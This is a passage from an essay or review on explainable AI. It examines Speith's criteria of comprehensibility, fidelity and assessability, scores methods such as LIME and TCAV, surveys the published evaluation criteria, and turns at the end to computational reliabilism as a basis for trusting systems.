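The moral argument is that an untrustworthy system is usually worse than a trustworthy one that nobody trusts. An untrustworthy system will either lose most people's trust in the long run or keep it by mistake, and mistaken trust can be disastrous. A racist system in a courtroom, for example, is likely to do wrong however the judge feels about it. A second argument, from sustainability, is that people adjust their trust to their experience, so trust in a bad system tends to collapse when the system fails, whereas a good system can earn more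 trust over time.

The moral argument rests almost entirely on condition (a). A fair system that nobody can evaluate would treat defendants just as well as a fair system that comes with explanations, so the argument favours building sound systems but gives little reason to explain them. The argument from sustainability works best where failures are easy to see. A driver soon notices when the navigation system gives wrong directions, but a recruiter may never learn that a rejected applicant would have been excellent. Explanations have more to contribute in hiring, where experience corrects misplaced trust slowly or not at all.

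### Comprehensibility, fidelity and assessability

Explanations need certain qualities to justify beliefs about a system. Speith, who co-wrote the trustworthiness definition, proposed three in *How to Evaluate Explainability?* (2022), when researchers had not agreed on a list of criteria or on how to test them. Two are comprehensibility and fidelity. Speith takes fidelity to be relative to the aspect of the system that the information is about, and allows a faithful explanation to simplify or omit details but not to contain outright lies. The third is assessability, which means that the information must allow someone to assess whether the system has a given desired property, such as fairness or safety.

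Assessability is needed because an explanation can be clear and accurate without helping someone judge the system. For example, a rejected applicant might learn exactly how the system converted her CV into a table but still be unable to tell whether it treated her fairly. An engineer looking for a fault in the conversion might find the same explanation very helpful, so anyone who calls an explanation assessable needs to say what it helps to assess.

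Comprehensibility and fidelity correspond to two of the three dimensions in the 2017 paper. The third was permissibility, and Speith explains in a footnote why assessability replaces it. The 2017 paper was about what makes a computational system trustworthy, and a trustworthy system should be permissible, which Speith takes to mean that it does well on desiderata such as morality, fairness, safety and reliability. The new criteria apply to information, which needs to be assessable so that somebody can find out whether the system is permissible.

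The change removes the oddity that a cover story could count as a permissible explanation and a candid admission of bias as an impermissible one. The admission is now simply a good explanation of a bad system. Permissibility still matters, but it comes in at a later stage:

assessable information → verdict on permissibility → justified belief about the system → adequate trust

Adequate trust here means trust that the person has good grounds for. If the person judges the system untrustworthy, the same steps lead to justified distrust. The last step can also fail, as it does for the elderly driver who knows that the navigation system is reliable and still won't trust it.

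The two properties can vary independently. In the table below, a hiring system has ranked April last, and Herbert, the human resources manager, wants to know whether that was fair.

| | Ranking permissible | Ranking impermissible |
|---|---|---|
| **Information assessable** | April has the least relevant experience, and a true explanation says so. Herbert can check it against her CV and has grounds for trust. | The system marked April down for being a Black woman, and a true explanation says so. Herbert has grounds for distrust and can overrule it. |
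| **Information not assessable** | April has the least relevant experience, but Herbert receives only a log of artificial neurons. If he trusts the ranking, he is right by luck. | The system marked April down for being a Black woman, and Herbert receives the same kind of log. If he trusts the ranking, he helps to discriminate against her. |

Herbert can tell the two columns apart only in the top row. The log in the bottom row looks equally meaningless to him whether or not the ranking was fair, so its likelihood ratio for him is 1.

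People also need their own standards to judge a system. Speith imagines that the hospital care robot enters a room, finds that the patient needs resuscitation, turns around and leaves. An expert then finds in the robot's logs that it had calculated an overwhelming probability that it lacked the power to complete the resuscitation, and a certainty that it could get back to its charging station. Speith thinks this explanation would give us sufficient reason to believe that the robot is working perfectly well. The patient's family might read the same explanation and conclude that no hospital should use a robot that gives up on a small chance of saving someone. Both sides could use the explanation to assess the robot, but they would disagree about what it ought to do, and more information about the robot would not resolve that.

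### Trust and the need for all three criteria

Speith gives three arguments for the criteria. The first is about acceptance and trustworthiness. Autonomous cars could reduce accidents, but only if people use them, and people will not use cars they don't trust. That trust has to be justified, because unjustified trust can be disastrous. People can't justify their trust with information they don't understand, so the information must be understandable. It must also be faithful, because in Speith's view a system that gives false information cannot count as trustworthy even if it otherwise works properly. Finally, the information must let people judge whether the car works as it should.

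This argument conflates what gets cars onto the road with what makes trust in them appropriate. A good advertising campaign could get cars onto the road without any explanation. The case for the three criteria depends on what makes trust appropriate, and it has the same gap as Kästner and colleagues' account, because a car's safety record might justify passengers' trust even if they don't know why it braked.

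### Responsibility for decisions that a system recommends

Speith's second argument, about responsibility and autonomy, better shows why a record might not be enough. Baum, Mantel and colleagues set it out at length, starting from what others have called a responsibility gap. If a fully automated system rejects April because of her race and gender, there may be nobody she can rightly blame.

They give two reasons to avoid such gaps. First, people who can be blamed for a bad decision have an incentive to decide carefully. Second, justice seems to require that April can demand an apology or amends from somebody. They compare her with Berta, who has nobody to blame because a natural disaster harmed her, whereas April was harmed by a system that many people built and chose to use.

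Those people may still be blameless. So many of them contributed that it is hard to single anyone out, and the developers may have had no way to foresee this result. Testing for bias often requires data that developers do not have, such as people's sexual orientation. Even the least biased system anyone could build might still go wrong for a small group, such as Black queer women from poor families. Baum, Mantel and colleagues conclude that a human should often make the final decision, with the system only giving recommendations.

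Giving Herbert the final decision is not enough to make him responsible for discrimination. A person is directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description. Someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert follows the recommendation of an accredited system that is secretly biased, he knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. An explanation that cites her race and gender would put him in a position to know. Even an explanation that cites her university, hobbies and postcode could make him suspicious, if he recognises the university as a historically Black college and the postcode as a mainly Black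 neighbourhood.

Herbert's position is worse when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he would put April in his top three because of her experience, grades, languages and work abroad, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which, so keeping her or dropping her would be equally arbitrary.

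To settle the matter, he needs to find out why his judgement differs from the system's. The two may rest on different facts, for example if he has miscounted her years of experience. Or they may rest on the same facts, treated differently, as when he counts her qualifications in her favour and the system predicts from the whole combination that she won't stay. Baum, Mantel and colleagues therefore favour explanations that give the system's reasons, their weights, and any facts that strengthen or cancel them. People usually resolve disagreements with each other in these terms.

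Baum, Mantel and colleagues also argue that Herbert faces a dilemma without explanations. If the system's recommendation matches his own judgment, or his own reasons are conclusive, the recommendation is pointless. If it differs and his reasons are not conclusive, he cannot use it responsibly. The first half of the dilemma is overstated, because a diagnosis is more likely to be correct when a second doctor independently reaches it. The second half is more persuasive, though Herbert could follow his own judgment or the system's, whichever has the better track record. Baum, Mantel and colleagues concede that this helps in some cases, but reply that the two records may be equally good and that it can be hard to establish a record at all for a task like finding the best applicant.

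They accept other exceptions. A self-driving car may have no time to explain an emergency to a human, and film recommendations matter too little to justify the effort. In other cases, the argument gives people a reason to want explanations even from a system with an impressive record, because Herbert can't tell from statistics about past decisions what he would be doing to April.

However, this argument is more about Herbert than about the system, because an explanation can make him responsible without making the system any fairer. An employer could exploit this by giving him hundreds of explanations a day and blaming him for whatever he missed. Baum, Mantel and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, saying that if Herbert knows too little about algorithmic bias to recognise the warning signs, the responsibility may lie with whoever failed to prepare him.

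Speith concludes from the argument that information must be at least comprehensible and assessable. The list should also include fidelity to the system's actual reasons. If the system rejects April because of her race but cites her lack of experience, Herbert can understand the explanation perfectly and still not know that he is discriminating.

### Fairness in a single case

The third argument compares two systems that both rank April last. One does so because she is the least qualified applicant, with no work experience and bad grades, and the other because she is Black and a woman. Their output is the same, so anyone judging whether April was treated fairly has to know how each system reached it. Speith infers that checking a system's statistics is not enough and that people must be able to assess individual decisions, which requires information that is both faithful and assessable.

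Statistics are more useful here than the example suggests. A system that ranks April last because of her race and gender will probably do the same to other Black women, and an auditor with enough cases could detect the pattern. The argument for explanations is stronger for people the statistics cover poorly. If only four applicants in a year belong to the group a system mistreats, or if nobody records who belongs to it, the overall figures can look fine. Even if a system treats Black women well on average, April can reasonably ask whether it treated her well, which the average doesn't show.

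### Nine explanation methods scored

Speith applied the three criteria to nine methods, most of them for networks that classify images. Several produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the result. The scores run from ++ (very good) to −− (very poor), and a question mark means Speith found no data.

| Method | What it provides | Comprehensibility | Fidelity | Assessability |
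|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change impact analysis | How the output changes when someone changes an input | + | − | + |
| LIME | A simple model that imitates the system near one input | + | −− | + |
| Vanilla backpropagation | A saliency map based on how sensitive the output is to each pixel | −− | + | − |
| Guided backpropagation | The same, ignoring pixels that count against the result | − | − | − |
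| Integrated gradients | A saliency map that adds up sensitivities between a blank image and the real one | − | ? | − |
| SmoothGrad | An average of saliency maps for slightly noisy copies of the image | + | ? | − |
| Grad-CAM | A heatmap of the image regions that mattered most | + | + | − |
| TCAV | How much a concept chosen by the user, such as "striped", influences a class of results | + | + | ++ |
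| Feature visualization | Artificial images that strongly activate particular neurons | − | + | −− |

These are Speith's own judgements, partly informed by other people's experiments, and Speith describes them as mostly theoretical. The low assessability scores for saliency maps draw on an experiment by Kim and colleagues, the developers of TCAV, who wrote a caption in the corner of each image. In one version, every taxi was captioned "cab"; in another, some captions were wrong; and in a third, they were random. Four of the saliency methods highlighted the corner to some extent in every version. The maps may have been faithful, since the network could have been using the caption a little each time, but they did little to help people judge whether a classification made sense.

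TCAV scores highest because its users can ask about whatever concerns them. Its developers, for example, found that the concept "male" mattered significantly more than "female" when a network classified images as showing a doctor. But TCAV measures a concept's influence on a whole class of results and does not explain single results. An auditor could use it to learn that a hiring system favours men, but April could not use it to learn whether her gender affected her own ranking. TCAV therefore does not provide what Speith's fairness argument requires.

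The fidelity score for change impact analysis seems too low. Speith argues that people who say they would have acted differently in other circumstances may still be hiding their real reasons. That is true of what people say about themselves, but change impact analysis is an experiment. If a tester changes only the gender on an application and the ranking drops, that entry influenced the result. The tester does not learn how it did so and cannot try every combination of inputs, but the finding is accurate within those limits.

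### Whether an unfaithful explanation can support a sound verdict

LIME's scores look contradictory, because it is hard to see how anyone could assess a system using explanations that are very unfaithful to it. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, requires a method to pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity before medical experts evaluate its usefulness, so they would never evaluate a method that failed on fidelity.

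*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME and presented evidence that it is useful. In one test, the experimenters randomly declared a quarter of the input features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. Simulated users then decided from explanations which predictions to trust. With LIME, they rarely trusted an untrustworthy prediction or rejected a trustworthy one, but with the alternatives they made more errors of one kind or the other. Speith also cites studies in which human participants used LIME to identify wrong classifications and to improve a classifier.

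Speith's two reasons for the low fidelity score have different implications. One is that LIME looks only at inputs and outputs, not the system's internals. This is no obstacle in the simulated test, where the correct answer depended only on whether the output changed when certain inputs were removed. Baum, Mantel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which LIME shows that a system labelled an animal a wolf because there was snow in the picture. People can see from this that something is wrong without knowing how the system works internally.

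The other, more damaging ground is that many implementations of LIME give unstable results and lack properties the method was supposed to have, as Amparore and colleagues found. An explanation that changes from one run to the next may be wrong even about how the system responds to its inputs. If it misses the influence of race on April's ranking, Herbert will reach the wrong verdict, however much LIME has helped other people with other pictures.

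Speith defines fidelity relative to the aspect of the system that the information is about. An explanation that is false in some respects can therefore support a sound verdict, as long as it is right about whatever the verdict depends on. The postcode case doesn't meet this condition, because the fair and the unfair system give the same outputs for every input, so a method that looks only at inputs and outputs can't distinguish them.

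An experiment in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the question matters. Paid online participants received one of several kinds of explanation, or none, and answered questions with known answers. Some judged whether the model's output would rise if a particular feature rose. Others judged whether its training data contained an error, in which the ages of some high earners had been replaced by the average age. Besides LIME, the experimenters tested SHAP, another feature attribution method, and GAMs, a type of model whose structure shows what each feature contributes. The percentages are average accuracies, with twenty participants in each group.

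| Question | LIME | SHAP | GAM | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output rise if this feature rose? | 69% | 41% | 46% | 49% |
| Did the training data contain the error? | 48% | 67% | 64% | 41% |

LIME was the only explanation that helped with the first question, probably because its simple model directly estimates how the output changes near a given input. For the second question, it was not significantly better than no explanation. The groups were small and the margins of error wide, but the reversal is hard to reconcile with a single plus sign for assessability, and a useful score would have to specify which question it applies to.

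Success at a task is also weak evidence that an explanation was true. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. LIME heatmaps, which highlighted the words that mattered to an AI model, raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by about 7, with overlapping margins of error, even though they gave no accurate information about the model.

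### Attempts to measure assessability

Speith admits that assessability is difficult to test because people might want to assess so many different desiderata. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that researchers across the field have proposed many evaluation methods without arriving at a gold standard. Measures of fidelity have received far more attention, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

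According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), user studies of fairness rely mainly on questionnaires about how fair a system seems to people. Only a few use an objective measure, such as whether people follow unfair recommendations. An explanation that makes a biased system seem fairer will therefore do well on the questionnaire, even though it makes people's judgments of the system less accurate.

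A better way to measure people's understanding of a system is to test what they can do. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, divide understanding into six groups of abilities: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Assessing means accurately judging when something about a system is inadequate or too likely to be inadequate. Experimenters can test it by asking participants to choose between equally accurate classifiers that use different strategies, one of which is bad. Speith and colleagues rule out self-reports as a measure because people can feel that they understand a system when they don't.

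They also distinguish between a system being fair and someone knowing whether it is. Assessing the system contributes mainly to that knowledge, and different people need different abilities to get it. April needs to assess whether protected attributes influenced her own rejection. Sam, an external auditor, needs to assess statistics about the system's behaviour and predict that it will continue to behave that way. An explanation that gives April everything she needs could therefore be almost useless to Sam.

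Guo and colleagues come closest to a metric, although they don't use the word assessability. They treat an explanation as a signal that someone receives before making a decision, and value it by how much it could improve the decision. The decision problem consists of possible states of the world, available actions, and a utility for each combination of the two. Let R_∅ be the expected utility of the best action for someone who knows only how probable each state is, and R_Z the expected utility for an ideal reasoner who also sees the explanation Z. Then

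Value of the explanation = R_Z − R_∅

To apply this to assessability, let the states be "the system is fair" and "the system is unfair", and let a correct verdict be worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose 80% of such systems are fair. Someone without an explanation should call every system fair, which is right 80% of the time. Now suppose 90% of fair systems and 30% of unfair ones have an innocent-looking explanation. An ideal reasoner would call a system fair if its explanation looks innocent and unfair otherwise. This is correct in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86% of cases, so the explanation is worth 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06.

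If 70% of unfair systems could produce an innocent-looking explanation, the explanation's value would fall to zero. It would still be some evidence of fairness, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. But even a system whose explanation looked bad would more probably be fair than unfair, so the reasoner would call every system fair regardless. Weaker evidence could matter if the utilities treated approving an unfair system as much more harmful than rejecting a fair one.

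Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from a system's input and output does not help an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows how they relate to the truth. Such explanations help people only because people don't extract all the information from the data they have. The proof does not cover explanations that show how two systems with the same outputs differ internally, the kind someone would need in the postcode case.

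The ideal value is an upper limit, so Guo and colleagues separately measure how much an explanation improves actual decisions. In one test, the task was to judge a model rather than use its advice. They trained two language-processing models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. The judge saw an input and a list of a model's most important internal features, and had to say which of the two models it was. Three features gave an ideal reasoner nearly all the attainable improvement, but the judge's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five. The judge was a language model standing in for a human, so these results are weak evidence of how people would perform. They do show that a judge can have enough information to reach a verdict and leave most of it unused. Anyone measuring assessability therefore has to specify whether they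 are measuring the information available or how well the judge uses it.

Such a test only works if the experimenters already know the right answer. Guo and colleagues knew which model was trained on toxic comments because they had trained both. Researchers could build hiring systems with and without a known bias and count how often people tell them apart. They could not do this when people disagree about what a desired property means, as with whether the care robot should have stayed with its patient.

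## Other published criteria and what each can show about a system

Researchers have proposed many criteria besides Speith's three. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports that Speith presented a review of 160 publications at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Together, the publications propose nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable systems, though many of these overlap or are the same property under different names. Someone deciding whether to trust a hiring system mainly needs to know what they could conclude about the system if its explanations scored well.

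### From expert systems to the twelve properties

In 1993 Swartout and Moore set out five criteria for explanations of expert systems, programs that reason with rules taken from human specialists. The criteria were fidelity, understandability, sufficiency (the system contains enough knowledge to answer its users' questions), low construction overhead (explanations add little to the work of building the system) and efficiency (explanations don't slow the system down). Fidelity was easier to achieve then, because an explanation could quote the rules that the program had applied. Understandability was harder, because users of systems such as MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could not easily follow explanations that only paraphrased the program's chain of reasoning.

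In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) condensed the literature into a Goodness Checklist of seven yes-or-no items. Someone who did not build the system judges whether the explanation helps them understand the software, is satisfying, is detailed enough, is complete enough, and tells them how to use the software, how accurate or reliable it is, and how trustworthy it is. The last two items come close to assessability. But no item covers whether the explanation is true, although Hoffman's 2019 slides list "veridicality or fidelity" first among the criteria in the literature.

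Users rate similar items on a separate Satisfaction Scale after working with the system. To test the scale, Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged about 43 points and the bad ones 30, a large but only marginally significant difference. The researchers had made the bad explanations sparse and partly irrelevant as well as partly false, so the result does not show that anyone noticed the false statements. People who don't know how cruise control works can't tell that an explanation of it is wrong, though they can see that it is sparse.

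*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) gives the most systematic list of criteria, with twelve properties. It reviews 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence for the method, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, and one in five tested it with users. The twelve properties include correctness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"). Completeness fills a gap in the 2017 definition of accuracy, which an explanation could satisfy by naming one real cause and leaving out another.

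Two other lists include properties of the system itself. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, proposed four principles: a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs (explanation), its explanations should be understandable to their users (meaningful), they should correctly reflect how it produced the output (explanation accuracy), and it should operate only within its knowledge limits. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) sorted the criteria from fifteen earlier surveys into eleven groups, four of which concern the model. More than half of the surveys mentioned performance, fidelity, explanation satisfaction and appropriate trust.

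*Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026) gives criteria for written replies to confused software users, not for the software itself. The criteria come from asking 17 people which features they found useful in such replies. The resulting advice is to write briefly and clearly, at about the reading level of a newspaper, to name a contact person or team, and to avoid emojis and advertising. Developers then wrote replies from the same bullet points, either by hand or with a language model that applied the guideline. In 204 comparisons, readers preferred the assisted version 117 times and the manual one 54 times, with 33 ties. The software was the same throughout, so satisfaction rose without any improvement in the system.

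### What a high score is evidence of

The table sorts the main criteria by what someone learns from a high score. Alternative names are in brackets.

| A high score is evidence of | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the explanation | Fidelity (correctness, soundness) | The explanation is true of what led to the output |
| | Completeness | It covers much of the system's workings or outputs |
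| | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| | Continuity (stability) | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | It shows why this result occurred and not another |
| | Covariate complexity | Its features mean something to people and interact in simple ways |
| | Compactness (parsimony) | It is short |
| | Composition | Its format and organisation make it clear |
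| | Confidence | It includes accurate probabilities, for the output or for the explanation |
| | Controllability | The user can influence it |
| | Representativeness (coverage) | The explanations cover many cases |
| A state of the user | Comprehensibility (intelligibility) | The user can understand it |
| | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| | Plausibility (coherence) | It agrees with what the user or an expert already believes |
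| | Satisfaction | The user feels that they understand |
| | Usefulness | The user does a task better or faster |
| | Trust | The user is willing to rely on the system |
| | Appropriate trust | The user follows correct outputs and rejects wrong ones |
| A property of the system | Performance | Its outputs are usually correct |
| | Fairness | It does not discriminate against protected groups |
| | Privacy | It protects sensitive information |
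| | Robustness | Small changes in the input change the output little |
| | Knowledge limits | It operates only in conditions it was designed for, and when confident enough |
| | Novelty | The input is not far from the data the system learned from |

All twelve of Nauta and colleagues' properties, all seven items on the Goodness Checklist and three of NIST's four principles belong to the first two groups. Nauta and colleagues deliberately treated fairness and safety as out of scope and excluded methods that use explanations to find out whether a model is biased. The criteria in the third group are about the system, but a system can meet them without providing an explanation.

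Even fidelity, the criterion most closely tied to the system, doesn't measure whether the system is any good. An explanation that accurately reports bias against April gets a perfect fidelity score, and so does an accurate explanation of a fair system's ranking, because the score doesn't depend on whether the reported behavior is fair. To reach a conclusion about the system, someone has to read a faithful explanation and compare it with a standard of fairness. They also need explanations of enough other cases to know whether this one was typical.

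Some criteria need evidence other than explanations. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) accept that explanations can help people verify properties such as fairness and robustness, but stress that explanations cannot guarantee these properties. They suggest adding data quality reports, extensive validation on external data, and regulation. The confidence criterion also needs other evidence, because the only way to establish that a system's stated probabilities are accurate is to compare them with how often it was right.

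One form of consistency can prevent an explanation from revealing a fault. For methods that observe only inputs and outputs, Nauta and colleagues include "implementation invariance", under which two models that always give the same outputs must get the same explanations. A method that fully meets this criterion would therefore give the same explanation for the fair and the unfair system in the postcode case.

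An explanation can also be evidence about a single output. In a talk at Dagstuhl, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation as a well-founded argument that a conclusion is valid. The argument need not describe how the model reached the conclusion. If its facts are true and its reasoning is sound, the reader has good grounds for accepting the conclusion. This works well for a factual question, but it would not help April, because there may be a sound argument for ranking her last even if the system did so because of bias.

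### Two schemes that put criteria in order

Most lists leave open which criteria matter most. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, arrange five of them in a hierarchy, where each arrow means "is a prerequisite of":

plausibility → intelligibility → usefulness

stability → faithfulness → usefulness

A useful explanation must be at least minimally intelligible and faithful. Faithfulness depends on stability, because an explanation that changes greatly between similar cases is unlikely to describe the model correctly. Intelligibility depends on plausibility because, according to Pinto and Paquette, people need an explanation to be plausible to make sense of it. Their example of an implausible explanation is that a model classed a student as disengaged because the student did well on a problem.

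An example of the scheme uses a neural network that detects students who "game" a tutoring program, for instance by exploiting its hints instead of learning. Participants see five consecutive actions by a student, coded as a grid of 24 features, and the patterns the network detects. They predict whether the network will flag the student, then choose which change to the grid would reverse the result. If they do well, the explanation was probably both faithful and intelligible, since a false or incomprehensible one would not have helped them. If they do badly, the test does not show which quality was missing.

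The features in this test have labels like "v07", so participants cannot tell whether the patterns are plausible. Anyone who succeeds must therefore have understood the explanation in some sense without finding it plausible. Pinto and Paquette concede that the test measures only a surface-level understanding. They also doubt another part of the hierarchy, because a model fitted too closely to its training data might behave erratically, which would make a faithful explanation of it unstable.

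*Evaluating Explainability*, the medical framework that requires three tests before experts judge usefulness, comes from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration. It applies the tests to two heatmap methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, used on a network that looks for lesions in breast X-rays. The images were synthetic, so the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was.

1. Consistency here means that small changes to an image should leave the explanation much the same. The researchers varied the radiation dose and rotated the images. The heatmaps changed noticeably even where the model's accuracy stayed stable.
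2. Plausibility is agreement with a human explanation or a known correct answer. They measured how far the highlighted region overlapped with the lesion, and Ablation CAM did significantly better.
3. For fidelity, they disrupted the model or its input and compared the heatmaps and the model's accuracy before and after. Ablation CAM did better again.
4. Usefulness requires medical professionals, who might do a task with and without the explanation. The case study did not include this stage.

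The order of the stages saves experts from spending time on poor explanations. The framework sets no pass mark for any stage and leaves developers to justify their own for each application. Löfström and colleagues also found no thresholds in the surveys they reviewed, so a researcher can say that one method scored higher than another but not that either is good enough.

### Plausibility before fidelity

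The medical framework's own example suggests that an implausible explanation can be informative. A classifier might distinguish sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlighted this text would be implausible but completely faithful, and it would reveal a dangerous fault. The framework tests plausibility second, on the grounds that an explanation that fails "may lack meaningful insight" regardless of its connection to the model. Developers who applied the stages strictly would reject the heatmap at the second stage and never find out that it was faithful.

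Pinto and Paquette's hierarchy has the same problem. They say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a fault in the model, but under their hierarchy such an explanation cannot be intelligible, and so cannot be useful. A teacher who was shown that a model classes good students as disengaged would understand the explanation and learn something important from it.

Selecting explanations for plausibility also weakens them as evidence. Suppose a faithful method gives medically sensible heatmaps for 90% of sound classifiers and for 10% of classifiers that read the patient information. A sensible heatmap then has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a sound classifier. Now suppose developers try several methods on each classifier and keep the one with the most sensible heatmaps, so that 95% of the sound classifiers and 80% of the flawed ones end up with sensible heatmaps. The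 ratio falls to 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so a sensible heatmap now does little to distinguish sound classifiers from flawed ones.

Plausibility is a reasonable test of an explanation method when people already know what the model relies on. If experimenters plant the only clue to the right answer in an image, a model that reliably succeeds must be using that clue, and a heatmap that highlights something else is wrong. With real patients, nobody knows for certain what the model relies on. An odd explanation may then result from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and as Nauta and colleagues point out, looking at the explanation cannot show which.

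Testing fidelity first would be better. Once a method has passed, an implausible explanation probably reflects something unusual about the model, and an expert can investigate. The model may be flawed, or it may be using a real sign of disease that radiologists don't know about. Markus and colleagues count such discoveries among the reasons for wanting explanations, and requiring explanations to agree with the expert would filter them out.

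### Trust as a criterion of quality

Some lists treat users' trust as a mark of a good explanation. Hoffman's 2019 slides include "Instills Trust" under user satisfaction. In *Requirements on Explanations*, Chazette, Klös and colleagues used their quality framework to build explanations into a navigation system, and they cite higher usage, acceptance and satisfaction as signs of success. These results don't show whether the system gave good directions.

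If trust is a criterion of explanation quality, the argument from good explanations to trustworthy systems is circular. Suppose a recruiter asks why she should trust a hiring system, and the vendor replies that its explanations are excellent because people who read them trusted the system more. The vendor has offered other people's trust as the reason for hers, and could make the same argument for a system that didn't deserve it.

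The usual reply is that the criterion is appropriate trust. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) states that an explanation should increase trust only where more trust is justified. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, good explanations help users understand the system better, which leads them to trust it appropriately and work well with it. One item on their Satisfaction Scale is that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool. An explanation that exposes a bad system would deserve a high rating on this item and a low one for instilling trust.

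Trust and appropriate trust are easy to confuse in practice. The trust questionnaire that Hoffman and colleagues recommend includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time." If a system makes mistakes, users who strongly agree are wrong, but their answers raise the score. Löfström and colleagues put trust, reliance and appropriate trust in one group of criteria, though they warn that an explanation method can produce high trust and a lower level of appropriate trust.

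One proposed measure of appropriate trust is whether users follow correct predictions and reject wrong ones. A single percentage would be misleading. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100. A user who follows it blindly makes 90 correct decisions. Another user, who follows 80 of the 90 correct predictions and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones, makes 88. The first user scores higher despite showing no ability to tell good predictions from bad, so researchers need to report the two kinds of case separately. The Dagstuhl participants sketched a study that would do this. Nurses would choose which patient should get an available intensive-care bed, first alone and then after seeing an AI ranking that is right 80% of the time. The researchers would count how often the nurses wrongly follow the ranking and how often they wrongly ignore it.

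The reply removes the circularity, but only because the experimenters know from another source which predictions were right. Such an experiment can show that a type of explanation helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones, but not that the system is good, since users could have appropriate trust in a terrible system by rejecting everything it got wrong. Someone who later sees the same type of explanation on an untested system has to assume that it works there as it did in the experiment.

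### What remained unsettled at Dagstuhl

One of the three evaluation challenges that Stumpf and colleagues name is balancing technical rigour with human concerns when choosing what to assess. The participants started from a mostly technical taxonomy that lacked or poorly defined criteria such as trust, cognitive load and the joint performance of people and AI. They wanted to add these criteria but still check fidelity and stability before running user studies.

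Researchers have yet to find consistent and reliable metrics, and they define even "consistency" differently. For Nauta and colleagues, it means that identical inputs get identical explanations. In the medical framework, it means that similar inputs get similar explanations, and in Löfström and colleagues' table, that different inputs do not get identical ones. Speith also complained that researchers fail to distinguish between understanding an explanation, an output and the model.

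The remaining challenge is to match the criteria and metrics to the use. End-user satisfaction matters little to a developer who wants to repair a model. An auditor checking whether a system is fair needs to understand it, and needs faithful, stable explanations that cover as many cases as possible. These criteria are sensible, but Stumpf and colleagues add self-reported trust, on the grounds that auditors should believe that they trust the system. An explanation that revealed discrimination would then score lower, because the auditor would trust the system less.

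Stumpf and colleagues are more cautious about what a fairness audit can achieve. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans, so there is no complete record of correct answers to measure anyone's trust against. The usual explanations also cannot establish whether the decision procedure as a whole was fair, or whether applicants received enough information about it. Stumpf and colleagues conclude that auditing needs kinds of explanation that XAI does not yet provide.

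## The view that testing, not explanation, justifies trust

A hospital can find out how often a skin-cancer classifier is right, without knowing how it works, by running it on photographs of moles and comparing the results with biopsies. If the results are nearly always correct, doctors seem to have good reason to rely on the next one, even if nobody can explain it. Computational reliabilism develops this idea into a theory of when people are justified in believing a computer's output.

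### Why reliabilists look outside the system

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed the theory for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who cannot access and check all the steps that would justify its result. Someone who knows the hardware well could check every step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could do this for a large simulation. Mathematicians likewise cannot try out every number in an infinite set, so they use general methods such as induction. Durán and Formanek think computing also needs a general method. Because nobody can survey the steps of a large simulation, the evidence of its reliability has to come from procedures outside it.

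Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal version compares two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

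Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, treats reliability as a system's propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. On this view, a past record is only evidence of reliability, because an unreliable system can have the same record as a reliable one without being likely to continue it.

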